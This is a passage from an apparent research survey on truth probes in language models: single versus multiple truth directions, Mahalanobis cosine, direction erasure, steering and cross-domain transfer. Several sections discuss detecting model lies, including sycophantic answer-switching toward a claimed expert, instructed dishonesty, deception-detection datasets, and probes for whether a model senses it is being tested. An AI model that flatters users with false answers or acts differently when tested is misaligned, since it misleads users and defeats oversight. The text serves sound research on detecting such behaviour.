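The experiment also needs a control in which the model plays no role but reads a reliable notice that the museum has moved to Lyon. The model should then plan a trip to Lyon, and a probe that measures belief should give the statement a high score. If the score stayed low, the probe would have missed a change in belief that any reasonable believer would make.

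## The view that there are many truth-related features

Models may have several truth-related features. Some might work across many subjects and others only within one. A probe would then pick up whatever mixture of these features separates its training examples, and probes trained on different data would have different targets. In that case, no single property, whether likelihood, consensus, belief or assertion, could replace truth as the target of all truth probes.

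*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* trained probes on seven sets of questions on general knowledge, biology, mathematics and reading comprehension. The labels recorded whether the model's answer was correct, so these probes predict a model's errors, not the truth of statements that researchers wrote. Probes transferred between general-knowledge sets but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and biology or mathematics.

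The researchers then compared the probes' weight vectors. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). When the researchers limited each probe to a few of the 3,584 numbers in an activation, probes for different tasks mostly used different numbers. They conclude that models probably have several geometries of truth, each specific to a kind of task.

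"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space this large would typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore indicate real overlap. The probes' use of different numbers is also weak evidence of separate features, because many numbers carry similar information and a probe limited to a few can use only some of them.

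### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that general and specific truth directions coexist in the same model, along with directions that some domains share and others don't. The researchers tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie:

| Domain | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional truth | "A triangle has three sides." |
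| Empirical truth | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level." |
| Logical truth | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C." |
| Fictional truth | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor." |
| Ethical truth | "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", in reply to a description of an action |
| Sycophantic lying | The model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The model makes a true statement after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest |

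For the sycophantic lies, they asked the model exam questions in science and mathematics. They then asked again, adding a made-up biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer. The model switched to the expert's answer 8.5 percent of the time, and they counted these switches as lies. In the honest comparison cases, the expert preferred the answer the model had already given.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on one another's domains, but their AUROC on the two kinds of lie was only about 0.55. A probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe.

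The transfer among kinds of truth could look better than it is because of how the data was made. For four of the five kinds, an AI model wrote true claims and then altered them to make false ones, sometimes by adding "not", so the word was a clue to falsehood in all four sets. This clue can't easily explain transfer to the ethical set, where either reply can be true. A classifier that uses only the wording, like Garg's, would show how much the clue matters.

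The poor scores on lies also need careful interpretation, because the true statement counts as the lie in the expectation-inverted set. On this set, a probe that perfectly tracked factual truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that perfectly tracked compliance with the instruction would have an AUROC of 1. A score of 0.55 fits neither, but a probe that tracked a mixture of the two could get it. The probe trained on this set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, so it had partly learned to score false statements above true ones.

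Some of the sycophantic answers counted as lies may be sincere. A model that changes its answer after a physics professor disagrees might have changed its mind. The model switched more often when it was less confident in its first answer, as it would if it were being persuaded. The researchers got similar results when they kept only cases in which the first answer was correct. The new answers in those cases were false, so the probes did miss falsehoods, but a probe for the model's current belief might be right to accept them.

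These labels also mean that the jointly trained probe can't be tracking factual truth, because it has to rank true statements above false ones in most domains but below them after the instruction to be dishonest. A feature for "doesn't mislead the user" would fit all the labels, and so would a combination of several features, each useful in some of the domains.

### A better measure of similarity

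By the ordinary cosine, many of these probes looked unrelated even when they transferred almost perfectly. The researchers therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

w_A and w_B are the weight vectors of probes trained on domains A and B. Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations for the test statements, this time including the difference between true and false ones. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on those statements, and each square root is the standard deviation of one probe's scores, so the whole expression is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If Σ is the identity matrix, the expression is the ordinary cosine similarity between w_A and w_B.

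Suppose each activation has two components, with variances of 100 and 1 and no covariance. Let the probes be w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because they differ only in their weights on the second component, which varies much less than the first. Variation in real activations is similarly uneven, and in this study most of it lay in fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions.

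The Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98 percent of the variation in probes' AUROC on new domains (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The formula almost guarantees the higher figure because it requires a probe trained on the test domain, which is nearly perfect there. Any other probe whose scores correlate closely with that probe's scores must also do well. The comparison shows that the ordinary cosine is a poor measure of similarity, but it doesn't explain why some probes agree and others don't.

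Other reports of separate truth directions rely on the ordinary cosine. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared directions for science questions, biology exams and TruthfulQA, and found cosines below 0.15 in two small models. But they also report that the direction for science questions beat the models' own answer probabilities by 6 to 20 percentage points on related exam subjects, so a low cosine evidently doesn't rule out useful transfer.

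A difference between two probe directions can also come from the prompt. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to show whether a model detects that it is being tested. Two directions from the same prompt wording but different examples had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Changing the wording but not the task text reduced it to 0.37. Two truth probes with a cosine similarity of 0.37 might therefore differ only because their datasets present statements differently.

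### Erasing directions

A jointly trained probe can hide specific features, and a probe trained on one domain can hide general ones. To separate them, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used a procedure that removes directions in stages:

1. Train a probe on all the domains together, and call its direction v, scaled to length one.
2. Remove that direction from every activation x by computing x − (x·v)v. For example, removing (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).
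3. Train another probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat. These are the general directions.
4. Do the same with groups of similar domains, to remove directions that only those domains share.
5. Train probes on one domain at a time. Their directions are candidates for domain-specific features.

The first general direction was 85 percent accurate on logical truths and more accurate on every other domain. Most of the directions from the last step were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the others.

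The researchers also used LEACE, which removes all the information a linear probe could use to tell true from false in a chosen domain. After erasing this information for one domain, they retrained probes on the others. These probes stayed accurate on their own domains, fell to chance on the erased one, and transferred well to some of the remaining domains but not at all to others. To explain this pattern, they estimated how much information each possible group of domains shares. Groups of three to six domains had the largest shares, rather than single domains or the full set.

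The number of directions is a less reliable finding, because it depends partly on the method. Suppose the activations for true statements average (1, 1) and those for false statements average (−1, −1), with noise of variance 1 in the first coordinate and 3 in the second. Truth changes these activations in only one way. Logistic regression finds the direction (3, 1), with an AUROC of 0.95. A second probe, trained after that direction is removed, finds (−1, 3), with an AUROC of 0.70, so the procedure produces two directions for one feature.

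Removing the difference in means, (1, 1), would have left a second linear probe nothing to find, because once two classes have the same average, logistic regression can do no better than give every text the same probability. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) removed the difference in means on three datasets of correct and false content, and detection fell to chance each time. They treat this drop as evidence that one direction dominates, but it follows mathematically from removing the difference in means.

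Even one narrow kind of truth can involve several directions at right angles to each other. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) asked models yes/no questions about cities, chemical symbols and animals, and searched for directions that control the answers. In Qwen2.5-7B they found five, all at right angles. Removing random mixtures of the five made the model give the wrong answer every time, compared with only 27 percent of the time in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Such directions may also affect one another. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one direction could change how strongly a model represented another at right angles to it.

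In neuroscience, finding a second mechanism for memory isn't enough to show that there are two kinds of memory, and the same applies to truth-related features in language models. Directions that work in one domain and fail in others are better evidence for separate features, although they could still reflect quirks of a dataset.

### Steering and further training

If the specific directions were only quirks, adding them to a model's activations shouldn't improve its answers. The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

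log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Steering along the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93. They were largest when the model already strongly favored the correct answer, and close to zero when it favored the wrong one. The domain-specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

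One possible explanation is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones and plays no role of its own in the model. The researchers also give a simpler explanation, that the questions test factual knowledge while the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The direction trained only on sycophancy lowered the difference even more than the general one did. A fairer comparison would use a general direction trained without the lies. Marks and Tegmark's experiments suggest that it might do better, since directions derived from statements about cities strongly changed the model's verdicts on Spanish translations.

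The overlap between domains also changes when developers turn a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on four kinds of truth (all but ethical) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily. The researchers suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether reversing it would make a model less sycophantic.

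### Layers, tasks and instructions

Poulis and colleagues found that a probe's results also depend on where and when it is applied. They trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on nine kinds of statement, with and without instructions.

In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities classified similar statements almost perfectly but ranked negated ones backwards. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction t_P accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, while the general direction t_G accounted for only about 10 percent, though it dominates in later layers. So two probes trained on the same data, but a few layers apart, can measure different things.

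Task difficulty also matters. Truth became readable later in the model for arithmetic than for simple facts, and was harder to read when the model had to count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on such statements had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.57 for a probe trained on the same kind of statement about only two cities. Performance fell as soon as the list grew from two cities to three, perhaps because the model can check two cities without counting. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the model's answers, so it isn't clear how often it counted correctly. They also acknowledge that their probes may have learned task-specific features.

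Their most striking result came from comparing probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles, although the facts and labels were identical. Probes trained with differently worded instructions had much more similar directions.

In a control experiment, Poulis and colleagues kept the question but left out "Answer:", and the direction was again close to the original one. The large change therefore depends on probing the point where the model is about to reply. A probe there may partly detect the coming "yes" or "no", while a probe at the statement's full stop can only detect what the model has computed about the statement so far. The two directions could reflect different stages of one judgment rather than two kinds of truth.

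### What transfer can show

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, distinguish two reasons why a direction might fail in a new setting. It may have picked up something that only correlated with the concept in training, or the model may encode the concept differently in the new setting. Only the second supports the view that there are separate features. The early failures on negated statements were largely due to the first, because the probes had picked up a mixture of association and truth. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.374 to 0.984 for transfer between deception datasets, and the poor transfer could have either cause.

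The opposite inference, that topics share one feature because a probe trained on all of them succeeds, is also unreliable. Suppose a model represents truth in the first number of an activation for cities, the second for sums and the third for biology, adding 1 to that number for a true statement and subtracting 1 for a false one. A probe trained only on cities would do no better than chance on sums. A probe trained on cities and sums would find the direction (1, 1, 0) and classify both perfectly, even though they share no feature, but it would still be at chance on biology.

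Now suppose that truth also changes a fourth number by the same amount in every domain. The probe trained on cities and sums then points along (1, 1, 0, 2), and it works on biology too. Training on more domains makes the shared part stand out, because it adds up while the specific parts are spread over different numbers. With k domains, the cosine between the difference-in-means direction and the shared feature is

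√(k/(k + 1))

This is 0.71 for one domain, 0.82 for two and 0.97 for 14. So to distinguish a shared feature from a combination, researchers need to test the probe on a domain that was absent from training. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* did not test its joint probe this way, since the training data included every domain used for evaluation.

Two other studies ran this test, with different results. Liu and colleagues trained on 14 tasks and got about 70 percent accuracy on three new ones. When they added training examples from the test datasets, the accuracy of logistic regression rose from 69 to 79 percent. One would expect these results if the tasks share some information about correctness and each also has some of its own.

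*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* trained probes on six of seven tasks and tested them on the seventh. They did much worse than probes trained on the seventh task, and using a more complex probe did not help. No weighted sum of the other six directions worked as well as the seventh task's own probe either. Training one probe on all seven tasks worked about as well as adding up seven separate probes, so the joint probe may be little more than a combination of the separate ones. The researchers argue that overlapping probes would have interfered with each other when added. But a component that points the same way in several probes would grow when they are added, so this result doesn't rule out a shared component. Six training tasks may also be too few for a shared component to dominate.

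The strongest evidence against entirely separate features is that probes can transfer between unlike domains. For example, a probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on one-step sums also worked on statements about cities. A fully uniform representation is equally hard to defend, because probes have failed on counting and some directions work in only one domain. This partial transfer falls short of the uniformity that Herrmann and Levinstein ask of a belief-like representation, unless researchers can predict where the differences will occur.

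The family view also needs to make predictions if it is to be more than a summary of past results. Its defenders could explain any pattern of transfer by adding a new feature for each domain. Karlekar and colleagues' method offers a more testable version. It fits one shared direction plus a separate correction for each setting, then tests the shared direction in new settings. The shared direction transferred for grammar, refusal and toxicity, but they did not apply the method to truth. A similar study of truth could estimate which domains share features and use this to predict how well existing probes will work on a new domain. Researchers can't use the Mahalanobis cosine to make that prediction, because calculating it requires a probe already trained on the new domain.
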